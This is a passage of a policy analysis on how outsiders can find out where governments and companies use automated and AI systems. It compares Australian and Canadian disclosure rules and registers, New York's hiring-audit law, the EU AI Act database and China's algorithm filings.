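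The review cannot show how many agencies broke their duty to publish, because an agency with the power to automate decisions may never have used it. Four of the 23 agencies disclosed that they automate decisions, a disclosure rate of 17% if all 23 do so. The rate would be 57% if the only users were those four and the three others with outside evidence of use. OAIC recorded no outside evidence for one of the four that disclosed, so its searches could easily have missed other users, though it may have looked less hard where an agency had already disclosed its use. The review also left out agencies without a specific power to automate decisions, which may still use software to score cases for staff to decide.

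The OAIC could have reduced this uncertainty by asking each agency whether it automated decisions. It also did not name the agencies with lower ratings, because its guidelines had not yet told agencies that the duty covered automation. That was fair to the agencies, but it means readers do not know which ones to send information requests to.

The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Tydd, later described the result more strongly. According to MLex's *Australian watchdog urges greater transparency in government AI use* (2026), she said in an August speech that only four of the 23 agencies had disclosed their use of automation as the Act required. This could suggest that the other 19 had all broken the law, which the review had not established.

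### What agencies must publish now

The OAIC revised its guidelines in July 2026. An agency that automates decisions should now publish the law that allows it to do so, the kinds of decisions it automates, the type of system it uses and any policies on automation. The guidelines also cover AI that a contractor uses to deliver services for an agency, if the contract entitles the agency to the relevant documents.

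Agencies usually do not have to publish the rules or algorithms themselves. The OAIC reasons that technical details may not help the public understand a decision and may raise concerns about fraud, security or intellectual property. But the royal commission wanted algorithms made available to independent experts, who would understand them.

In January, OAIC recommended that every agency with the power to automate decisions publish whether it used that power. It later dropped the recommendation for agencies that do not use the power, because the Act does not require them to publish anything. So if an agency publishes nothing about automation, outsiders still cannot tell whether it has nothing to disclose or is ignoring the duty. During the consultation, the Department of Education warned OAIC about the administrative burden of new publication requirements. That concern is reasonable for long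 lists of decisions, but an agency would need only a minute to write that it does not automate decisions.

From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will also require government agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The duty extends to programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to such a decision, so it may cover some scores that staff rely on. It probably would not cover the regulator's fee calculator if the calculator uses only information about companies.

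### Statements about AI

Federal agencies must also publish AI transparency statements, under government policy rather than an Act. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets the rules for government technology, gave them until February 2025 to describe in general terms how they use and manage AI. The policy binds most departments and agencies, but only encourages statements from corporate entities, defence bodies and intelligence agencies. As with the British register, agencies face no penalty for failing to comply.

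Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall (2025), in *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI*, looked at 224 agencies six months after the deadline. They found 29 statements easily and 101 links after a deeper search, which they described as a compliance rate of around 45%. They cautioned that some agencies did not have to publish a statement and others might share one.

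Another reason to be careful with the figure of 29 is that it partly reflects the limits of the researchers' software. In the full study, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair's *AI Transparency in Practice* (2026), 29 is the number of statements whose text their first program extracted from Google results. A refined version returned 110 links, and the researchers think the first one probably failed on PDF files and slow-loading pages. They did find that very few agencies linked to their statement from a main menu, although the DTA recommends doing so.

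The compliance rate depends mostly on which bodies a researcher counts. OAIC supplied the list of 224 entries, and only 198 of them matched a body with its own website. The researchers could not limit the count to agencies bound by the policy because the DTA had not published a list of them. In November 2025 the DTA gave them a list of 92, and they understood that the DTA considered all of these compliant. They then identified another 30 bodies that might be bound but for which they could find no statement. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) separately found statements for 101 of 173 bodies.

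| Bodies counted | Number | With a statement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries on OAIC's list | 224 | 101 | 45% |
| Entries with their own website | 198 | 101 | 51% |
| Pan and colleagues' list | 173 | 101 | 58% |
| The DTA's list and the 30 other bodies | 122 | 92 | 75% |
| The DTA's list | 92 | 92 | 100% |

The last two rows are the best guide to whether agencies obeyed the policy. The DTA considers some of the 30 bodies to be outside the policy (Johnson 2026, *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*), so the true compliance rate is probably above 75%. But it may not be 100%, because the DTA's list was unreliable. It included a preventive health agency that had closed in 2014, and the researchers could find neither a website nor a statement for it.

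People affected by a system may not care whether the policy binds the body that uses it. The 30 bodies without a statement included the National Disability Insurance Agency, which funds support for disabled people.

### What the statements contain

Each statement covers a whole agency, and the DTA does not require it to list individual systems. Pan and colleagues found that the statements had a median length of 498 words and a reading level suited to university students. Every statement referred to compliance with laws or policies, but only 41% defined AI.

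Weatherall and colleagues read 110 statements. In 14, the agency said it did not use AI, and in another five the researchers could not tell whether it did. The online safety regulator, for example, wrote that it "may employ AI" in software engineering and data analysis. The federal police wrote that they were exploring ways to "enrich data", which could mean removing noise from a recording or predicting who will commit a crime.

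Some of the vagueness comes from the DTA's rules. Agencies must state whether the public may directly interact with AI, or be significantly affected by it, without human review. In 19 statements, agencies repeated or paraphrased this wording to deny any such use. The Treasury's is one of them, so readers can't tell whether the department keeps AI away from the public entirely, uses it only in minor ways, or uses it in important decisions that staff then check. Weatherall and colleagues suggest asking about each separately.

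The most useful statements described particular systems. IP Australia, which registers trade marks, said the public could use a fully automated tool to check a proposed trade mark. Anyone can test that description by trying the tool.

### A central list and unpublished registers

The DTA published a central list of statements in March 2026, as the researchers had recommended. It announced that all 94 agencies bound by the policy had met their publishing obligations and that another 20 bodies had published statements voluntarily (DTA, 2026). The list no longer includes the defunct health agency, but it includes the Net Zero Economy Authority, which appears to be one of the 30 bodies whose statements the researchers could not find.

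The list makes the statements much easier to find and shows which agencies the DTA considers bound. But the DTA notes on the list's page, *Australian Government AI transparency statements* (2026), that it does not validate the statements, so the list does not show that agencies comply with the rules on content. Weatherall and colleagues had found seven agencies that used AI but did not address human oversight at all, although the rules require it.

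A revised policy from December 2025 also requires each agency to keep a register of the AI uses the policy covers and to assess their impact every year. These registers will probably resemble the British and American lists more closely than the statements do, but agencies do not have to publish them. Outsiders can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and an agency that follows the policy could not reply that it has no register.

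### Slow requests and an abandoned reform

Australian agencies normally have 30 days to answer a request. In the year to June 2025 they received 43,456 requests, 25% more than the year before, and made 27% of their decisions late. They released everything in 21% of decisions and part of the information in 54%, and refused the remaining 25%.

These figures include people who ask for their own files. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined other kinds of requests to three departments in *Administration of the Freedom of Information Act 1982 by Selected Entities* (2026). The departments decided to release documents for only 43% of these requests. In 79% of cases, they had not kept the evidence of a reasonable search that their own rules required. So if one of these departments tells someone that it holds no documents about an AI system, that person has little reason to be confident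 in the answer.

Requesters can ask the Information Commissioner to review a refusal. In 2024–25, 62% of the Commissioner's review decisions replaced the agency's decision. This suggests that a review is worth trying, although, as with the British appeals, it is not the error rate for all refusals. A review can take years, though. In early 2026, staff were still prioritising applications from 2020 and 2021, according to OAIC's *Caseload reports and focus areas 2025-26*. New applications rose by 46% in the nine months to March 2026 from the same period a year earlier (OAIC, 2026).

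When an agency releases a document in response to a request, it must generally publish it in a "disclosure log" within 10 working days so that other people can benefit too. OAIC examined 30 agencies' logs in *Disclosure log desktop review 2026* (2026) and found that 20 of the agencies had missed this deadline for some documents.

The government tried to restrict requests in 2025. Its amendment bill would have let agencies reject any request they expected to take more than 40 hours, introduced a fee, ended anonymous requests and widened the grounds for refusal, according to The Point's *Who spent big in Canberra's last election*. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 6 November 2025. The government withdrew it from the Senate on 5 March 2026, shortly before independents, Liberals and Greens planned to vote it down, according to the Justice and Equity Centre's *The Albanese Government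 kills off its own FOI secrecy bill* (2026).

The 40-hour limit would still have been higher than Britain's 24-hour limit for central departments. It would have covered the time DWP staff had already spent on Lotz's request, but not extracting the code.

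## Canada: a researchers' list and a government list

Canada has two lists of government AI systems. University researchers published one in April 2024 after searching from outside government, and the federal government published the other in November 2025 from its own records. Both are incomplete, but anyone who knew how many systems appear on both could roughly estimate how many appear on neither.

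### What researchers found from outside

Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario leads the Tracking Automated Government (TAG) register, which she developed with Britain's Public Law Project. Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024) lists four other researchers who worked on it. The team used news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access to information requests, the Canadian term for freedom of information requests.

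The work took two years and found 303 automated tools, 95% of them federal, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Only about 15 were at other levels of government, although the provinces run most health care, education and welfare. At least two provinces publish their own lists. Ontario's rules on AI require one, according to the Government of Ontario's *AI use cases in the OPS Valid data*. In Quebec, a February 2024 decree led the Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Affairs to collect AI uses from public bodies.

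The TAG register includes software that the tax agency uses to predict how a court would rule, and a system that sorts applications for temporary visas. It also includes projects that have ended, such as the defence department's use of AI to shortlist job candidates and assess their personalities, which stopped in March 2021. Redden said her sources often did not show when a system had started, whether it was still in use or what data it used. The 303 tools are therefore ones that public bodies had used or tried, and an unknown number were no longer operating.

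Reporters had trouble following up on some entries. A document tabled in January 2023 showed that the Canada Border Services Agency was developing an algorithm to find guns in X-rays of mail. The agency refused to give an update to The Canadian Press, whose report CTV News carried, arguing that disclosing details of its targeting and enforcement might make them ineffective. That is a good reason to withhold which gun parts the algorithm misses, but a weaker reason to withhold whether the project had ended, even if a smuggler might find that useful too.

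### The government's register

The Treasury Board Secretariat, which manages the federal public service, published the AI Register on 28 November 2025. It lists 409 systems from 42 institutions, including early experiments. The oldest system dates from 1994, according to the Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The Register leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers and virtual assistants.

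Officials compiled the government list from existing sources and asked departments to verify it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. This produced a first version quickly, but a system missing from those sources could easily have stayed missing. The plan had included a commitment to publish information on how developers trained each model, and on quality checks, bias and security. The published entries mostly cover simpler facts, such as a system's purpose, users, stage, data sources and supplier. The Secretariat asked the public to suggest improvements between January and March 2026 and planned to report the responses that autumn.

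*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 44% of the systems were in development and 39% in production, so only about 160 were in full use. About a fifth used personal information, but nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. External suppliers had built 38.1% of the systems, including 46 built by Microsoft.

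The federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies, so roughly four in five have no entry. Many of these are small and may use no AI beyond ordinary office software. In September 2025, a Treasury Board official told Global News that every medium-sized or large department had at least a handful of AI projects.

### What entries omit about human judgement

Das and colleagues found that 86.3% of the systems, or about 353, were for government employees. These systems can still affect the public. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search/SSAName3 helps officers identify high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the Register. Its entry gives almost no information about how officers use the matches, such as whether they must stop everyone the system flags or are free to ignore it.

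The entries also rarely describe how agencies train staff to recognise a system's mistakes. Some indicate uncertainty, such as those that describe legal research tools as pilots. Others suggest that a system is reliable without giving evidence. One describes software that verifies identity documents for social insurance number applications. It refers to "certain criteria" that an application must meet, but does not mention that a poor photograph or a new kind of forgery could cause an error.

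Das and colleagues argue that these omissions make AI look like a dependable tool instead of part of a decision that someone could contest. They are right about the effect on the reader, but the entries are weak evidence of what agencies actually do. An agency could train its staff well and not mention it, especially if the form has no question about training. The government could fix much of this by adding a few fields to the form, such as the British form's questions about human review.

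### How many impact assessments appeared

Federal departments had a narrower duty to disclose before the Register existed. Since 2019, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required them to assess how automated systems may affect people's rights and publish the results. In an article carried by Western News (2024), Redden and Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University counted only 18 published assessments.

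Eighteen published assessments looks very low next to 303 tools. The Treasury Board said this was because the directive covers only AI with a direct impact on individuals or businesses, which many federal uses do not have. Some tools clearly have no such impact, such as the one that looks for marine mammals in aerial photographs. The rate of compliance therefore depends on how many tools needed an assessment, and nobody appears to have counted them. Departments had published 60% of the required assessments if 30 tools needed one, but only 20% if 90 did.

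The immigration department, IRCC, states in its *Question Period Note* that it assesses every automated system that supports officers' decisions, whether or not the system uses AI. Outsiders could test part of this claim by looking for a published assessment for each relevant IRCC entry on the Register. At present this would be slow, since Das and colleagues found few signs of completed assessments in the entries. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, recommends making this kind of related data easy to reach.

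### Systems on only one list

The best-known omission from the federal Register is Chinook, which IRCC uses to process applications for visitor visas and study and work permits. Das and colleagues could not find it there under that name. IRCC found in December 2020 that Chinook made officers 18–30% more efficient, so it was already in use nearly five years before the Register appeared.

IRCC may not regard Chinook as AI. Its briefing for a parliamentary committee, *CIMM* (2024), distinguishes Chinook from the department's "advanced analytics and automation systems", which the department says operate independently. Chinook's omission from the Register may therefore be consistent with the Register's scope. But an applicant who has heard that software helped an officer refuse thousands of permits would find no entry for Chinook there.

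The researchers' list has gaps too. Das and colleagues cite a finding that only 4% of its 303 tools, or about 12, had a published government assessment. If that count dates from the same time as the 18 assessments, about six of the assessments were probably for systems the researchers had not listed, although one tool may have had several assessments. The April 2024 TAG register could not have included newer systems such as GCTranslate, a government translation tool launched in September 2025.

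### Estimating the total from two lists

Nobody appears to have published the number of systems on both lists, and Canada has had no known equivalent of the Dutch audit that counted 433 systems. If the overlap were known, outsiders could estimate the total with a method ecologists use to count fish. Ecologists mark and release one catch, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose researchers have found n1 systems, the government has listed n2, and m systems are on both lists. If the government's list is a fair cross-section of all systems, the researchers should have found about the same share of that list (m / n2) as of all systems (n1 / total). Setting these two shares equal and rearranging gives:

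total ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the researchers list 100 systems, the government lists 400, and 40 appear on both lists. The researchers have found 10% of the government's systems, so their 100 systems are probably about 10% of the total, which would be 1,000. Together the lists contain 460 different systems (100 + 400 − 40), which leaves about 540 on neither.

The researchers' list has about 288 federal tools, and the government's list has 409 systems. If 200 entries appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be about 590, while an overlap of 50 would give about 2,360. Someone would have to match the entries to find the actual overlap before either estimate could be used.

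Even then, the formula works only if systems on one list and systems not on it are equally likely to be on the other list. The table shows two imaginary governments for which this is not true. Each uses 1,000 systems, of which the researchers list 100 and the government lists 400.

| Government | Type of system | In use | Researchers' list | Government's list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
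| A | Conspicuous | 200 | 80 | 160 | 64 |
| A | Obscure | 800 | 20 | 240 | 6 |
| B | Enforcement | 500 | 80 | 100 | 16 |
| B | Office work | 500 | 20 | 300 | 12 |

Under government A, both lists are more likely to include systems that are easy to notice. They share 70 entries, so the formula gives 100 × 400 / 70, or about 571, which is far too low. Both lists omit most of the obscure systems, but the large overlap makes them look more complete.

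In government B, the researchers concentrate on enforcement while officials mostly list office tools. The two lists therefore share only 28 entries, so the estimate rises to about 1,429, which is too high.

One remedy is to make a separate estimate for each type and add the results. For government B this gives 80 × 100 / 16 = 500 enforcement tools and 20 × 300 / 12 = 500 office tools, which add up to the correct total of 1,000. The total is exact because the made-up figures assume that the lists are independent within each type. In practice, systems are easy enough to sort into enforcement and office work, but much harder to sort by how conspicuous they are.

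The Canadian lists could make the estimate too low or too high. The Treasury Board's existing sources may include documents that Redden's team also used, which would increase the overlap and lower the estimate. But the lists appeared 19 months apart, the older one includes projects that had ended, and systems may have different names on each list. These differences could reduce the number of matches and raise the estimate. If 10 of the 40 shared systems in the first illustration went unmatched, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,333.

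A careful estimate would therefore first exclude ended projects and anything outside the Register's scope, which may include Chinook. It would still miss systems that neither researchers nor officials could have listed.

### Slow answers and special handling

Redden's team relied partly on access requests, which federal institutions should normally answer within 30 days unless they extend the deadline. In the year to March 2025, institutions answered 22% of requests late, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *Observations on the state of the access to information system (2024-2025)*. But IRCC received 83.3% of all requests and answered most of them on time. Without IRCC, the late share rose from 30.1% the year before to 35.5%, even though the overall late share fell.

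Some of that increase may come from a change in the mix of requests. Outside IRCC, the number of requests fell by 27.6%. Beeby, in *A shrinking landscape for transparency*, quotes a Treasury Board document that attributes the fall mainly to the border agency, where more people now ask for their own information under the Privacy Act instead. If the lost requests were quick to answer, the share of late answers would rise without anyone working more slowly.

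People made 1,138 complaints about missed deadlines between July and September 2026, up from 701 in the same months of 2025, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *Quarterly statistics*. Of these complaints, 73.8% were about IRCC, so the rise does not show that requests about AI have become slower everywhere.

A complaint can help. The Commissioner stopped investigating 850 cases that quarter, most often because her office's work had already got the requester an answer. She can also order an institution to act. Her orders in cases about delays and extensions rose from none in 2019–20 to 329 in 2024–25, according to figures the Office of the Information Commissioner (2026) prepared for a parliamentary committee.

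In *Spin Control and Freedom of Information* (2005), Alasdair Roberts, who studies public administration, found that Canadian departments singled out information requests from journalists and political parties for special handling and took longer to answer them. Journalists may ask for documents that need more careful review, but a department's wish to prepare for bad publicity is not a legal ground for delay.

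The Commissioner's published figures do not show whether this still happens. Outside IRCC, the media made 16.5% of requests in 2024–25, but the figures on late answers do not separate media requests from others. Departments could show whether it does by publishing response times for each type of requester.

The Privy Council Office, the prime minister's department, answered only 57% of requests on time in 2024–25. The Commissioner issued 63 orders against it the following year, up from 42, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026). World Press Freedom Canada (2026) reports that the department ranked second worst of about 265 institutions, ahead of only National Defence.

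Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by asking informally for files that an institution has already released to someone else. Institutions received 59,839 informal requests of all kinds in 2024–25, almost twice as many as the year before. An informal request would help someone check or update an entry on the TAG register, but not find a system nobody has asked about.

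## Private companies: New York, the European Union and China

Freedom of information laws seldom cover private companies, so a job applicant screened out by a company's software usually has no right to request the company's documents. South Africa's law, a rare exception, lets people request a private body's records if they need them to protect a right. European data protection law lets people ask a company for the data it holds about them, but not for a list of the software it uses.

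Outsiders therefore depend more on disclosure duties. New York City has placed one on employers, the European Union mostly on firms that sell AI systems, and China on firms that offer AI services to the public. (Some governments also make developers of frontier models publish safety information, but this does not show where companies use the models.)

### New York's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. The law covers software that helps employers screen job candidates or choose staff for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision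 Tools (AEDT)*. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. The city keeps no central list of the audits, so anyone looking for them has to search each employer's website.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

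If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone suing the employer under another law could use the ratio as evidence.

New York City's AI hiring law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's test is met if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

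Suppose two firms buy the same ranking software. The first gives the ranking 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, so it has to publish an audit, while the second weights all three equally and doesn't have to. Outsiders can't see the weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer that decides it is exempt.

### What a missing notice can mean

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for these disclosures in October and November 2023. The students acted as job seekers, but did not apply, and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

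These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with nothing on its website may not use a covered tool. It may have sent its notices by email, which the law allows, or posted its documents somewhere the students didn't look. It may also be in breach, because it has never heard of the law, is using a tool while it waits for an auditor, or has decided not to post its audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where the public can't tell whether an employer has complied.

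A compliance rate can't be calculated either, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. The 14 posted audits would mean 70% compliance with the duty to publish one if 20 of the 267 employers used covered tools, but only 10% if 140 did.

The researchers also arranged for the non-profit Consumer Reports to email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two others supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. This may have been a success if the law was meant partly to discourage the use of biased tools, but the students could not have learned of it from the company's website.

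The published audits were remarkably favourable, with only 9 of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

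Employers have a financial reason to publish only good results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination suit can cost far more, so a lawyer might well advise a client to risk the fine.

The students searched within months of the law taking effect and mostly checked employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses. A later search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. That is still very few for a city with as many employers as New York, but the total for comparison is again unknown.

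### The state audits the city's enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had made test complaints about hiring tools by phone to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

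Better call handling would have a limited effect, because candidates usually learn about a tool from the employer's notice. Those who get no notice have the best grounds for complaint but are the least likely to know it.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about auditors' independence and the data they had used. Nobody had confirmed these potential violations, and one company could account for several of them. But the department had clearly missed a lot, and it had neither followed its own workbook for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office.

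The choice of companies is a more serious weakness. The department took them from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, so it checked only employers that had disclosed something. The review could not have found an employer that was using a tool in secret.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because the department had hardly looked for such evidence. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to monitor annual audits and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

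Sources disagree about the department's powers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, say the Comptroller believes the law allows proactive enforcement. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). A subpoena for an employer's software contracts and scoring rules could provide the information the students were unable to get.

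The department may now be more willing to try. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, became commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has since given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The inventory would be for the company and its lawyers, but the department could demand a copy.

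### The European Union's database

The EU's AI Act places the main duty on providers, the firms that develop AI systems and sell them or put them into use under their own name. Article 49 sets out who must register, and Article 71 requires the European Commission to run the registration database.

| Who registers | What they register | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Purpose, inputs, basic logic, countries where it is available | Everyone |
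| Provider that judges its system exempt from the high-risk class | The system and the reason for the exemption | Everyone |
| Public authority using a high-risk system | Its use, with summaries of impact assessments | Everyone |
| Provider or public authority in policing, migration, asylum or border control | A shorter set of facts | The Commission and certain national authorities |

High-risk systems include those that filter job applications, assess creditworthiness or decide who gets public benefits. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, go on national registers instead.

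Private companies that only use a high-risk system do not register, so the database will show that a recruitment product is on sale in Spain, but not which Spanish employers have bought it. An employer that builds its own tool must register, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. The Act also requires companies to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. A rejected applicant should therefore find out about the tool, but a reporter surveying employers would have to find those applicants to learn the same thing.

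Even the non-public section of the EU database is incomplete. Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers of police and border systems leave out the description of the systems' inputs and logic, and authorities that use the systems leave out the summaries of their impact assessments. National supervisors can demand more information during an investigation, but it isn't in the database. The secrecy might be easier to defend if the regulator received the details withheld from the public.

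### Systems that providers declare not high-risk

A provider can decide that a system in one of the high-risk fields poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. Software that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify. Software that profiles people, which would include most tools that score applicants, is always high-risk. The EU test therefore gives suppliers of hiring software less room to avoid regulation than New York's, which can exclude a score if the employer also gives weight to other criteria.

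A provider that claims this exemption must still register the system, and the 2024 text also required it to summarise its grounds. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this registration duty as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The change would have reduced paperwork for systems that providers consider harmless, but it would also have let them leave wrongly exempted systems off the register.

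Parliament and the member states kept the duty, and the final vote took place on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). If New York had the same rule, the 23 employers that told Consumer Reports they were exempt might have had to declare their exemptions and reasons on a public list, which would have given a regulator a starting point for checking those claims.

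The rule does not cover every self-exemption, because a provider registers nothing if it decides that its product falls outside the high-risk fields altogether or is not AI. The Commission's guidelines treat logistic regression as outside the definition of AI, which will make it easy for providers of some scoring tools to argue that their products are not AI. The Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

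### When the duty begins

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Registration depends on the high-risk classification, so in practice it will begin when those rules apply.

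The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. That is a fair reason to delay requirements that depend on the standards, but a weaker one to delay registration, since a company can give its product's name and purpose without a technical standard.

The delay may also leave permanent gaps. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, the Act generally covers it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply. A recruitment product launched in 2027 and left largely unchanged might never appear in the database.

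### iBorderCtrl and commercial secrecy

The European border project iBorderCtrl shows how little an information request may achieve where a register is closed to the public. Companies and universities built a system to question travellers before they reached the border. An animated border guard asked the questions, and software looked for signs of lying in the traveller's face. The research project ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million of EU money.

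The project's existence was public, and the EU's Research Executive Agency managed its grant. In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician who later joined the European Parliament, asked the agency for documents on its approval of the project and for the project's own reports, including those on ethics. The agency released some material and withheld the rest to protect the partners' commercial interests. EU law permits this unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

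Breyer sued, and in December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour. It found that the agency had not dealt with his request for the approval documents and could not withhold general discussion of the ethics and law of lie detection. But the agency could withhold assessments of the technology that the partners had developed. The court accepted that people have an interest in debating whether such technology is desirable and deserves public money, but thought the partners' duty to share their results after the research would satisfy that interest. The Court of Justice rejected Breyer's appeal in September 2023, almost five years after his request.

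The ruling makes sense for descriptions of how the software analyses faces, which a competitor could copy. It makes less sense for an assessment of whether the software might wrongly flag honest people as lying, which a competitor could use only to argue that its own product was better. Travellers and taxpayers would have good reason to read that assessment. Waiting for the results also means that the public debates a project after the money has been spent.

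In 2019 the journalist Ludovica Jona took the test at the Serbian–Hungarian border and answered honestly. She and Ryan Gallagher reported in The Intercept that she later requested her personal data and learned that the software had judged 4 of her 16 answers to be false. One traveller's result can't establish an error rate, but it is the kind of evidence about performance that Breyer's lawsuit failed to obtain.

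The AI Act would not make a similar project much easier to examine. It treats lie detectors for border control as high-risk instead of banning them, so their entries will go in the non-public section. It also excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research.

### China's compulsory filing

In China, companies must file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The duty took effect in 2022 for services that recommend content, and the regulator later extended it to synthetic media and generative AI. By law, it applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". The rules do not define these phrases, but in practice they cover every AI service open to the public, including chatbots and image generators from abroad, according to Pi and colleagues.

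By one count, organisations in China had filed 5,822 entries as of November 2025. About 87% were for generative AI, either services for the public or technology supplied to other businesses. Of the 3,787 organisations that filed, about 76% had filed only one algorithm, while the internet company Tencent had filed 33. Some local governments reward filing, and Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per algorithm. Companies may therefore have inflated the total by splitting their products into several entries, though nobody seems to have measured this.

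The company gives the regulator far more than the public sees:

| Filed with the regulator | Published |
|---|---|
| Business licence and the identity of the person responsible | Company name |
| Security self-assessment, on a form for that type of algorithm | Type of algorithm |
| How users reach each function, and monthly user numbers | Product name and main purpose |
| For large models, rules for labelling data, blocked keywords and test questions | Filing number |

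One argument for keeping the test questions secret is that a company could otherwise train its model to pass them without making it safer elsewhere. But the secrecy also protects censorship, because the blocked keywords would show the public which subjects the government wants chatbots to avoid.

Even the short public entries can be informative. The AI company DeepSeek first appeared in the June 2024 list, seven months before the release of the model that made it famous. The entry showed that the company had a service on file, but not how capable its later model would be. Pi and colleagues argue that such entries reveal patterns across an industry even when each contains little information about one system. Finding those patterns takes some work, because the regulator publishes the entries in batches of Word documents with no search page.

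### Britain's register and China's

Britain's register lists tools that government bodies use, while China's lists services that companies offer. A Chinese police force's face recognition system and a British bank's credit model would therefore both be missing from their own country's register.

The British records are much fuller and easier to search than China's, but China does better at making companies keep their filings current. Chinese providers must report changes within 10 working days, and app stores now ask for a filing number before listing a new app. British bodies decide when a change is big enough to report and have no deadline for reporting it.

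A 2022 record in the British register describes a tool to help Hampshire and Thames Valley police judge the risk of further domestic abuse. It lists 46 risk factors, an unusual level of detail. An impact assessment was due before the police used the tool, but by 2025 nobody had added it to the record. Readers could learn only from other sources that the police had put the project on hold. In 2022 a House of Lords committee had called for regular checks of the register and some penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

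China's stricter rules may not make its filings more accurate. Pi and colleagues studied how the two systems are supposed to work, but could not observe how Chinese officials check what companies submit. For large models, those checks include testing and repeated meetings with local officials, a procedure with no explicit basis in law. A company that must satisfy an official before launch has a strong incentive to file, but also to write what it expects the official to accept.

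### Who decides, who checks and what happens on default

| | New York | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the duty applies | The employer | The provider, though it must register some exemptions | The provider at first, but the regulator can block the service |
| Who checks | An auditor the employer hires, and the city, mostly after complaints | National authorities and, for some systems, the Commission | The regulator before launch, and app stores |
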